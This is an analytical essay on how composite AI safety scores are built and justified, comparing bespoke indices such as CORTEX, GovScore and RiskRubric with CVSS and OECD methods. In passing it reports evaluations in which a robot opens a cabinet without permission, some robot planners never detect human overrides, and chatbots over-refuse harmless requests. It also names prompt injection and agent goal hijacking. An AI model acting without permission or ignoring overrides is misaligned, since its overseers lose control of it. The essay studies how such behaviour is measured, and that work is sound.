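# Composite safety scores for AI systems: what justifies them, and how they compare with established evaluations

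## What a composite safety score is made of

A composite safety score is one number that summarises several measurements of an AI system or the company that makes it. A fixed formula or a panel of judges produces the number. The measurements can be as different as the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses, the accuracy of its factual answers and the quality of its developer's whistleblowing policy. Nonprofits, academic groups, security organisations and commercial testing firms publish these scores, usually out of 10 or 100 and sometimes as letter grades.

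Statisticians were using composite scores to rank countries on qualities such as competitiveness, sustainability and technological progress long before such scores were applied to AI. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building these scores, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 of them. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) used a definition in which the components have no common unit of measurement and no obvious weighting. Gross domestic product avoids this problem because market prices supply the weights, but a percentage point of truthfulness has no market price.

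### From an idea to a number

A composite safety score starts with a construct, the attribute that the score should measure. "Safety" is an unusually loose construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) distinguishes the broad idea people have in mind from its explicit definition, the test that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. According to the paper, AI researchers tend to jump from the broad idea to the test. Two scores for the same system can then disagree, and nobody can tell whether the disagreement is about how safe the system is or about what "safety" means.

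*Toward a safer future* (2026), the article in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its safety index, defines the index narrowly. The index covers how reliably models refuse requests for help with harms that nearly everyone condemns, while still answering harmless requests. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. The name "Safety Index" suggests broader coverage than this, but a reader can find out what a high score means.

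The definition also determines how the measurements relate to the score. In a reflective score, one underlying attribute causes all the measurements. A World Bank blog post gives the example of food insecurity, which causes worry about food, poorer food and missed meals, so these signs should rise and fall together. In a formative score, such as the Human Development Index, the measurements jointly make up the thing scored. A safety score could be either kind. If refusals, truthfulness and careful conduct all come from one disposition in the model, researchers can look for that disposition in the data. If "safe" is shorthand for a list of things people want, someone has to choose what goes on the list, and that choice cannot be corrected from data alone.

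The next components are the axes, which are the dimensions that the composite combines, and an indicator for each, which is the concrete measurement that stands for it. An indicator can misrepresent its axis in many ways. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They warn against treating such proportions as harm, because halving a toxicity score need not halve the damage done. In their figures for one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, the model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These rates look similar, but sexual content made up about 5.9% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, and self-harm about 0.05%. When each failure rate is multiplied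 by how often the topic comes up, the expected frequency of unrefused requests is roughly 800 times higher for sexual content. The problem here is one of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

The remaining steps are arithmetic, but the choices made in them affect the score. Normalisation converts indicators with different units or ranges to a common scale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit's expert panel grades AI companies, converts letter grades to numbers using the American grade-point system, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Weighting then sets how much each axis counts. Artificial Analysis, for instance, gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones. Finally, a formula combines the results. Most formulas allow some compensation, meaning that a high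 value on one axis makes up for a low value on another. The choice of formula can change scores substantially. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on the average of their responses to varied versions of each test item, and then on the worst response to each item. Switching from the average to the worst response lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points, even though the models' answers were the same.

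This invented example illustrates the steps with three AI systems tested on four axes. Each figure is the percentage of test items that the system handled correctly. The last axis covers work as an agent, where the system acts through software tools instead of only answering questions.

| System | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless ones | Truthfulness | Safe conduct as an agent | Plain average |
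|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 90 | 88 | 20 | 74.0 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 74.25 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 73.75 |

The three systems' averages are within half a point of one another, but the systems behave very differently. A is an excellent chatbot but misbehaves in four out of five agent tasks. B is mediocre throughout and complies with a quarter of harmful requests. C refuses 40% of harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal when the harmless request resembles a harmful one. A company that wants a question-answering service with no access to tools would probably pick A, but no company should let A manage its payments.

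The last step turns the number into a rank, a grade or a pass-or-fail result. B ranks first, but one more point on any axis would bring A level with it. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an earlier index from the research group behind Emmerson and colleagues' work. Its grade cut-offs are 80, 65 and 50, so all three systems would earn a B, "Good". On the later index's fifteen-band scale, the same averages would fall among the B+ grades. A pass mark of 74 would admit A and reject C, although C behaves safely as an agent three times as often as A. None of these results follows from the measurements, because people chose where to draw the lines.

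The OECD handbook divides the construction of a composite score into ten steps. Four of them mainly check the score rather than help produce it, so a builder can skip them and still publish a score that looks finished. For these checks, the handbook calls for studying how the indicators move together, testing how much the score depends on the builder's own choices, tracing it back to the underlying data, and comparing it with other measures.

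### What the score describes, and what people do with it

Safety scores rate three different things. One is a model's behaviour, as in the Artificial Analysis index. Another is a company's practices, as in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from testing before release to whistleblower protection. Seven reviewers see evidence on every indicator in the domains assigned to them and grade each domain by their own judgment, with no fixed formula for weighing the indicators. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the domains.

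The third object is the risk of one deployment, meaning a particular system with specific permissions doing a specific job. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a scoring system that starts with a flaw's technical severity and raises the score according to what the AI agent around it can do, such as act without approval or keep long-term memory. A flaw that rates 2.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale can score 7.1 in a sufficiently autonomous agent. In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone will barely lower the risk.

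The three objects are easy to confuse, partly because some scores incorporate others. The Future of Life Institute's company grades, for example, use several model benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety suite. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* pointed out that a strong governance score does not show how a model will behave in a specific deployment.

Composite scores also differ in how they are used. The most familiar use is ranking models, which requires only that the scores put them in the right order. For example, the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

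Tracking companies over time is more demanding, because the scoring method has to stay the same. OpenAI scored 2.31 (C+) in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and 2.28 (C) in the July 2026 edition, so a loss of 0.03 points lowered its grade. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss, but its causes are hard to separate. Between the editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and took on a new reviewer, and xAI for the first time did not return the company survey. The institute kept 35 indicators from the earlier edition so that readers could follow trends, but a change in score can still reflect changes in disclosure or the scoring method as well as in conduct.

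Certification is the most demanding use of a composite score. To certify a system is to assert that it meets a requirement, and people act on a certificate without looking further. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, proves that under any weighted average of two or more components, one system can outscore another while doing worse on the component that matters most. Systems A and C are such a pair. A leads by a quarter of a point overall but trails by 40 points on agent conduct. The paper concludes that a composite may rank systems once they have met a safety requirement but cannot establish that they have met it. Establishing that requires a threshold, which is a level of one capability or risk that triggers a required response regardless of the other results.

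### Bespoke and established scores

A score is bespoke, or ad hoc, when its author chose the axes, scales, weights and formula without outside validation or an agreed standard. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2012) describes the same situation among country rankings. It calls an index a "mashup" when existing theory and practice offer little guidance, so its producer is free to make an unusually large number of choices. The word "bespoke" describes where the choices came from, and they may still be good ones. A field without settled theory has to begin somewhere, and the OECD notes that the framework behind gross domestic product took some fifty years to develop.

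"Established" is the more ambiguous term, because it can mean that many people use a score, that its method is public, that a respected institution backs it, or that evidence supports it. A score can have any of these without the others. A published benchmark may not be widely used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that by March 2024, evaluators of leading models were using only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Use doesn't validate a score either. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reports that organisations find its A-to-F model grades useful in procurement and deployment decisions, which is evidence of demand but not of accuracy.

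Institutions can also back a score before there is evidence for it. OWASP documents its full formula, including a rule that even strong protective measures can cut a score by no more than a third. It says this limit is a "provisional anchor" that the designers agreed on and that has yet to be calibrated against real deployments. That disclosure is more useful than OWASP's name alone, but the limit is still a considered guess.

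Validation is the sense that matters most, and it too needs a qualifier. Evidence might support construct validity or predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts an independently recorded outcome. In either case, the evidence applies to a particular setting. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an instrument valid in one context may fail in another, so users must examine it again each time they move it. A refusal test that works for a public chatbot may reveal little about the same model inside a hospital's records system. According to the OECD handbook, a composite's justification lies in its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. Fitness is much harder to achieve than acceptance.

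### One number or several

A single score is easier to publicize than a set of results, since a headline has room for a C+ but not for 37 indicators. In its summary of the July index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it aims to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that reputational pressure can offset the commercial pressure to cut corners. Scores can also help people compare different kinds of risk. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain that without numbers an engineer cannot tell whether a chatbot's fabrications are more dangerous than a recommendation system's slow loss of accuracy, and they want scores that fit into audits and risk registers. A composite score also saves time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a testing company's public record, lists separate benchmark results for 78 model releases. A buyer who has an afternoon to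 choose among ten of them will have to combine the results somehow, most likely in their head, with weights they never write down. Critics can at least challenge a formula that has been published.

But a composite score loses information. Readers cannot recover the 20 from the 74.0, and the 20 may be the only figure that matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes an overall reliability score for agents but leaves safety out of it, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still average very well. The paper treats any deterioration in safety as a separate hard constraint. Choosing weights also involves a value judgment, even when the weights are equal. In the example, equal weights make one point of truthfulness worth exactly one point of safe conduct, and a reader who sees only the total has no reason to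 question that choice. Publishing the method is only a limited remedy. Emmerson and colleagues built their dashboard to expose its own assumptions, then surveyed 21 volunteers who had explored it. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

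## How bespoke safety scores are built and what grounds their authors give

People who build bespoke safety scores justify their choice of axes and weights in five main ways: they follow a convention, rely on expert opinion, point to the formula's mathematical properties, borrow from another field, or use data. These grounds vary in strength. A convention makes a score familiar, and an expert may know things that nobody has recorded, but only data can show that a choice was wrong. Five recent scores draw on all of these grounds. Four rate safety, risk or human control, and the fifth rates autonomy but has the most elaborate mathematics.

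### Five formulas

Muhammad and colleagues built CORTEX to score 29 kinds of AI vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data and prompt injection, where hostile text in a model's input takes over its behaviour. They rate each vulnerability's likelihood and impact from 0 to 5, multiply the two, and use a curve to turn the product into a number U between 0 and 1. Five more numbers describe the deployment: its social sensitivity (C), governance tier (G), technical exposure (T), public reach (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). With the default weights, the formula is:

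CORTEX score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Higher scores mean more risk. Prompt injection in a general-purpose chatbot comes to 0.756, which falls in the "High" tier.

GovScore, from *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), is meant to measure whether people can keep a robot under control while it works. In the paper's worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that it cannot see. One robot opens a cabinet without the required permission and finds the mug. Another asks a supervisor, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and then opens the same cabinet. Both complete the task, but the first scores 0.58 for respecting permissions and the second scores 1.0. GovScore averages four families of metrics, each with a weight of 0.25: permissions, recovery from faults, safe upgrades and accountability. Eighteen metrics within the families also have weights, so the formula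 has 22 adjustable weights.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten axes of autonomy, including planning, memory and self-revision, into an AAI-Index. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each axis score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and takes the root given by the total weight. A zero on any axis therefore makes the index zero. Eight axes have a weight of 1, self-revision has 1.5, and embodiment, which covers acting through a robot body, has 0.5.

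RiskRubric produces the A-to-F model grades of the Cloud Security Alliance. The original version sent each of more than 40 models over 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones, and also checked matters such as training disclosures and licence terms. A weighted sum of six axes then gave a score from 0 to 100. The alliance's chief technology officer, Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced a second version that also covers AI agents and the servers that supply them with tools. It has new weights:

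| Axis | Original weight | 2026 weight | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | +1 |
| Excessive agency | none | 16% | +16 |
| Reputation | 5% | none | −5 |

AIRA-F is a first draft of a severity score, written by someone with a background in medicine and none in security. The author had reported a failure in an AI product's filters, heard nothing from the vendor for weeks, and looked for an existing score to use in a more professional report. The usual choice, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates software flaws and does not cover psychological harm. AIRA-F rates seven factors from 1 to 4 and adds them up using weights. Physical safety, mental health and harm to vulnerable people count double. The chance of triggering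 harm by accident counts one and a half times, and legal exposure, weak safeguards and effects on society count once.

### Reasons for the axes and weights

CORTEX makes the most use of data from outside the laboratory. Muhammad and colleagues write that they sorted more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into their 29 groups, although the counts they print add up to 624. They set each group's likelihood by how its count ranks against the others. But these counts depend on people noticing failures and reporting them. Interface features that make users overtrust an AI system had two reports, and abuse of feedback loops had three, so both received a likelihood of zero. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases are affected by underreporting and by geographic and sectoral bias.

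The data are also used only for the likelihood rating. Muhammad and colleagues say that impact still depends heavily on expert judgment, and the deployment numbers are their own interpretations of laws and standards. For example, CORTEX assigns uses of AI that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk" a governance value between 0.85 and 1.00, a range that does not appear in the Act. Muhammad and colleagues want severity to have the most influence on the score while leaving substantial room for failed controls and regulatory scrutiny, which explains why severity has the largest weight but not why that weight is 0.35 rather than 0.5.

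In their main demonstration, the weights hardly matter. All 29 vulnerabilities belong to the same imaginary chatbot, so the five deployment numbers add the same 0.4375 to every score. The vulnerabilities are therefore ranked by likelihood times impact, as risk managers have done for decades.

Qin and colleagues use a different convention, equal weighting, which they call a neutral default. They say the 22 weights are "not empirically calibrated". Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because each metric's weight depends on how the designer grouped the metrics. The permissions family has three metrics and the accountability family has six, but each family gets a quarter of the total. Each permissions metric therefore gets a twelfth and each accountability metric a twenty-fourth, so the rate of unauthorised actions counts twice as much as the completeness of the audit log. Qin and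 colleagues don't argue for that ratio, though someone may well want it.

RiskRubric's changes rest on expert opinion. Catteddu explains that the reputation axis mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour. Excessive agency, which covers whether a system stays within its assigned scope, gets an axis because threats such as hijacking an agent's goals have become mainstream. These are sensible reasons for changing the axes, but they don't explain why excessive agency should have a weight of 16% or why security should lose five percentage points. A model that scored 90 on all six original axes and 40 on excessive agency would drop from 90 to 82 without behaving any differently. Catteddu writes that the updates make scores "more representative of real-world risk", but the announcement includes no comparison with real-world outcomes.

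RiskRubric's scores draw on the measured success rates of attacks, along with ratings of impact and likelihood, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026). The success rates are evidence about a model, but no number of attacks can show that security should count for 20% of the total.

Expert opinion is also worth more when the experts have no stake in the result. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk helped develop the new scoring method and co-authored the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026). Tumeryk is also one of the first three firms that will produce scores under the method. Industry standards often develop this way because the people who know a subject tend to work in it. The alliance keeps control of the method and requires firms to disclose when they are scoring their own or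 an affiliate's product, but users still have good reason to want evidence from outsiders.

Three of the scores borrow from other fields. Muhammad and colleagues take CVSS as a precedent, although they cite criticism that it fails to measure severity properly. AIRA-F follows the style of rating scales in medicine and psychology. Chojecki draws on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness. Borrowing can give a new score a workable layout, but the evidence behind the original does not carry over. An autonomy score of 0.8 is not twice 0.4 in the way that one civilisation can use twice as much energy as another, because autonomy has no physical unit. Chojecki treats the Kardashev scale as a mnemonic and sets separate numerical thresholds for each level, which is a reasonable way to use an analogy.

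AIRA-F rests mainly on the value judgment that human welfare comes before technical or business concerns. It states this openly, and no dataset could settle the matter. The draft also has an arithmetic error. It gives the maximum score as 30, but under its formula seven ratings of 3 add up to 31.5 and seven ratings of 4 add up to 42. Seven ratings of 1 add up to 10.5, so a harmless weather app would be classed as "medium risk". The draft asks for comments, and a reviewer could find and fix the error in a few minutes.

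### What a bounded, monotone formula proves

Muhammad and colleagues defend their curve as nonlinear, monotonic and bounded, and Chojecki lists similar properties for the AAI-Index. A bounded score stays between fixed limits, which makes it easy to show on a dashboard. A monotonic score never moves in the wrong direction when an input rises. Both properties are useful, but an author can prove them without testing any AI system.

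Mathematical properties such as being bounded, or never falling as an input rises, are weak evidence that a score measures safety. They describe how the output depends on the inputs, whereas a claim to measure safety is about how the inputs relate to the world. Suppose someone counts the letters in a model's name, divides by 100 and caps the result at 1. The score is bounded and never falls as the name gets longer, but it has nothing to do with safety.

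A monotone formula can move a score in the wrong direction if an input is scaled backwards. In CORTEX, a higher governance value raises the risk score. Muhammad and colleagues assign high values to systems that the law regulates strictly, which makes sense if strict regulation signals danger. But they also assign 0.85 to 0.95 for "robust AI system governance across all phases and actors", so a company that improves its governance can raise its system's risk score.

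GovScore has a similar problem with human overrides, where a supervisor orders a robot to stop or change course. Its accountability formula gives more credit for shorter response delays. Two of the four robot planners that Qin and colleagues tested never detected an override, yet the results list their delay as zero, the best possible value. The planner that detected and obeyed every override has a delay of 0.5. The two unresponsive planners still scored lower on accountability because of other metrics, at about 0.5 and 0.4 against 0.98 for the responsive one.

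Muhammad and colleagues want the curve in their CORTEX score to amplify the most serious risks, but it flattens as risk rises. The formula is U = 1 − e^(−kx), where x is likelihood times impact, divided by its maximum of 25, and k is 3. Raising likelihood times impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. After weighting, that step from a very serious risk to the worst possible one raises the CORTEX score by about 0.014.

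A bounded score may also not use its whole range. With the default chatbot settings, every vulnerability scores between 0.438 and 0.770, so none can reach the "Critical" tier, which starts at 0.85. A failure that never happens still scores 0.438 for the chatbot and 0.595 for facial recognition in public surveillance. The chatbot's score for reinforcement misalignment is also 0.595, although this group of failures, in which a model learns to pursue the wrong goal, has the highest impact rating on the scale.

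The commentary on a formula also sometimes contradicts it. Discussing systems without audit trails, Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering the residual risk value from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03. Under their formula, this change lowers the score by 0.0075. Checking only that the formula is bounded and monotone would not reveal the discrepancy.

Chojecki's index cannot distinguish between the two lowest levels, fixed scripts and basic language-model agents. Neither has any capacity for self-revision, so both score zero, even though the agents can plan and use several tools. Chojecki regards the zero as a useful penalty for lopsided systems, and the separate thresholds do tell the two levels apart.

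Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, a self-improving "baby AGI" becomes a superintelligence after using a finite amount of resources. One condition is that every axis below its target keeps rising by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources. Another requires the same of the system's lead over human experts. The result follows largely from these conditions, because anything that keeps rising at or above a fixed rate eventually reaches a finite target. The proof gives no reason to think that real systems improve so steadily, and Chojecki makes no claims about actual systems.

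### How far each score got through the ten steps

The table compares each score's construction with the ten steps in the handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. "Yes" means the author carried out the step, however well or badly. "Proposed" means the author described the work but left it for later. The RiskRubric column is based on the alliance's announcement and descriptions of its method.

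| Step | CORTEX | GovScore | AAI-Index | RiskRubric | AIRA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define what the score measures | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2. Select indicators and data | Yes | Yes | Proposed | Yes | Rating scales only |
| 3. Handle missing data | No | Partly | Partly | Not reported | No |
| 4. Study how the indicators move together | No | No | No | Not reported | No |
| 5. Normalise | Yes | Yes | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
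| 6. Weight and combine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an error |
| 7. Test how the builder's choices affect the score | Inputs only | Three sets of weights | Proposed | Not reported | No |
| 8. Trace the score back to its parts | Yes | Yes | Proposed | Yes | No |
| 9. Compare with other measures | No | Task success only | Proposed | Not reported | No |
| 10. Present the results | Yes | Yes | Proposed | Yes | Partly |

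The fourth step is the most neglected, and it would have quickly revealed a problem in CORTEX. Muhammad and colleagues list default values for six types of AI system, from an experimental model to public facial recognition. In all six, the governance value is the social sensitivity value plus 0.05, and residual risk equals technical exposure. The formula therefore treats what are effectively two considerations in the default settings as four. For example, the EU's "high-risk" category raises both sensitivity and governance, so a single legal classification counts twice.

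For the seventh step, Muhammad and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew 1,000 random sets of inputs for each of ten vulnerabilities and recalculated the scores, keeping the weights fixed. The typical simulated score for discriminatory outcomes was 0.769, compared with the original 0.770. They take such close matches as confirmation that CORTEX gives a stable baseline. But they had centred the random inputs on the original values, so the simulated scores were bound to be close to the original ones. The simulation is useful for showing how much modest errors in the inputs would matter, but it can't show whether the inputs or weights were right.

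Qin and colleagues went furthest in testing their score on working systems. They ran four robot planners through 125 scenarios in simulated homes, with restricted objects, failing sensors, software upgrades and human overrides. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule. A planner with added governance controls scored 0.944 and completed 69.6% of its tasks, while one built only for task success scored 0.577 and completed 89.6%. Two planners modelled on published robot designs scored 0.723 and 0.636. The ranking by score stayed the same under all three sets of weights.

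This was a real test, because GovScore could have failed to separate the planners, but it was a fairly easy one to pass. The winner had a permission checker, a detector for changing conditions, a version checker and an activity log, which closely match what GovScore rewards. Qin and colleagues included the two published designs to make the comparison less circular, though they tested only simplified imitations of both. The recovery family, which makes up a quarter of the total score, barely separated the planners. All four scored at least 0.997 on it, including one that responded to faults by blindly retrying, and Qin and colleagues conclude that their scenarios were too easy in this respect.

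The experiment shows that GovScore can distinguish systems with known differences in design, but its developers call its ability to predict how well robots behave in deployment "undemonstrated". To test this, they propose following robots after release and comparing their GovScore rankings with incident rates, audit findings and compliance records.

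## Putting unlike measurements on one scale

CORTEX multiplies ratings from 0 to 5, and AIRA-F adds up ratings from 1 to 4. Both treat a rating as an amount, so a 4 counts for twice as much as a 2. But the person who gave the 4 may have meant only that the item was worse than one rated 3. Whether it makes sense to add or multiply ratings depends on their kind of scale, and the usual classification of scales is eighty years old.

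### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s a British scientific committee spent years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), a psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the dispute was really over the word "measurement". He defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things by a rule, then sorted scales by how freely someone could change the numbers without losing information.

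| Scale | What the numbers record | Example | Permissible change | Suitable average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football shirt numbers | Any one-to-one relabelling | Mode |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean |
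| Ratio | All of these, from a true zero | Length | Multiply by a positive constant | Mean |

Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if no permissible change of scale affects whether it is true. "This plank is twice as long as that one" is meaningful because it holds in both inches and centimetres, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives as an example of two equally legitimate ways to measure the same thing. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test because 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

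Rankings based on averages or products of ordinal ratings can fail this test. Suppose a reviewer rates two chatbot flaws for likelihood and impact on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". A data leak has low likelihood and very high impact, while bad travel advice is medium on both. The table shows the results with the steps numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, which keeps them in the same order.

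| Flaw | Average, first numbering | Product, first numbering | Average, second numbering | Product, second numbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 3.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Bad travel advice | 3 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

The leak is worse under the first numbering and the travel advice is worse under the second, although the reviewer's opinions are the same. Anyone who averages the ratings has to argue that the steps are equal in size. Converting letter grades to grade points requires the same assumption. Multiplying ratings also requires a true zero. The AAI-Index uses a geometric mean, which *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement* lists under ratio scales, drawing on Stevens's later work. A zero on each axis of the index therefore has to mean that the system has none of that ability.

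Stevens conceded in 1946 that most scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averaging scores on them often led to "fruitful results". The error from averaging depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's categories today ignore the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

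The categories are also hard to apply to AI tests, because the same number can be on different scales for different questions. A model that refuses 80% of test prompts refuses twice as many as one that refuses 40%, but as a measure of safety the refusal rate may be only ordinal, since some prompts are harder or more dangerous than others. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers together, is one attempt to build a better scale. A practical compromise is to assign other plausible numbers to the labels and check whether the conclusion changes. A flaw that rates worse than another on every axis will stay worse under any numbering that keeps the order.

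### Ratings in older risk scores

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to anticipate what could go wrong with a product. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Raising one rating from 1 to 2 doubles this number, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%.

A failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a frequent nuisance 3 × 5 × 5 = 75. The team may be happy to fix the nuisance first, but the order would reverse if the top severity rating were numbered 13 instead of 10. In 2019 the American and German car industry groups behind a widely used handbook on the method replaced the multiplication with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings.

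A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, often coloured like traffic lights. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says matrices are popular because they are simple, and that people recommend them when data are scarce. But in 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that they can do worse than ranking risks at random. This can happen when more likely hazards tend to be less severe, a pattern that Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, calls quite common. The invented example below uses a matrix with two levels of likelihood, divided at 50%, and two levels of impact, divided at a loss of $50 million.

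| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 60% | $10 million | $6 million | Medium |
| In between | 40% | $40 million | $16 million | Low |
| Rare and severe | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | Medium |

The matrix ranks the largest expected loss last, whereas a random ranking would sometimes get the order right. AI risks could easily follow this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes constantly and disasters are rare.

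Dividing a scale into more steps helps less than one might expect, because people may mostly use only a few of them. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4.

### The dispute over the vulnerability score

The best-documented argument over ordinal arithmetic concerns CVSS, the severity score for software flaws that CORTEX takes as a precedent. CyberScoop describes it as the most common indicator of how dangerous a vulnerability is, despite periodic calls to scrap it. In version 3, an analyst chooses a label for each of eight properties of a flaw, and the system turns the labels into numbers. For example, the number for the attacker's location is 0.85 if the attack can come from anywhere on the internet, 0.62 if it must come from the local network, 0.55 if it requires access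 to the machine and 0.2 if it requires physical presence. The formula multiplies this number by three others to measure how easy the flaw is to exploit. Another part of the formula raises a term to the fifteenth power.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected, first in 2018, that the CVSS specification justified neither its numbers nor its formula. They likened its claims to "faster + fastest = 6". They also argued that too many organisations used the basic severity score to judge their own risk (TechTarget, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*). One of these critics, Art Manion, was a CVSS contributor and a member of the group that maintains it, according to his *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017).

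The most careful reply comes from Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), and Spring was also the first author of the Carnegie Mellon critique. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, they concede much of the criticism, agreeing that "such math is invalid in most cases". They explain that the system's maintainers sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those judgments. The mathematicians could not make it fit perfectly. Mell and colleagues defend the equation as a black box that is acceptable for ranking vulnerabilities, provided someone tests the rankings.

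They ran such a test with 66 combinations of labels that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. Twelve experts compared the combinations in pairs, and a voting procedure merged their answers into one ordering. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most. All but one of the 66 fell in the right severity band. This is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' opinions. But all twelve experts belonged to the maintainers' group, and they did not check whether flaws with higher scores do more damage. More than 2,400 other combinations were not tested.

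Version 4 replaced the equation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the nonprofit that owns CVSS, explains how the maintainers sorted 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. They ranked the groups with Elo, the algorithm that rates chess players from their game results. The gap in Elo points between two groups predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other.

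The maintainers then compressed the ranking into the old severity bands so that 9.0 would still mean "critical". As a result, equal gaps in the final score no longer correspond to equal gaps in Elo points. Only five of the group's 30 or more members helped choose the boundaries between bands, and the maintainers averaged the five members' choices. FIRST now tells users not to assess risk from the base score alone, which addresses the complaint about misuse.

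CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre where Manion worked, has its own version of CVSS 4, which uses decision tables to assign a severity category and leaves out the numerical scores.

### An extension for AI agents

OWASP builds its score for AI agents on top of CVSS 4. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest version in March. The formula is:

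Agent score = (V + (10 − V) × F/10 × T) × M

V is the CVSS score, T reflects whether attackers have a working exploit, and M is the reduction for protective measures. F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent's features, such as autonomy, tools and memory. Each rating is 0 for "none", 0.5 for "partial" or 1 for "full".

OWASP warns that the resulting scores are not interval data. It tells users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are "critical". This advice is sound, but the ten ratings that go into the formula are ordinal too. For example, the formula counts partial autonomy as exactly half of full autonomy, and nothing in the method justifies that.

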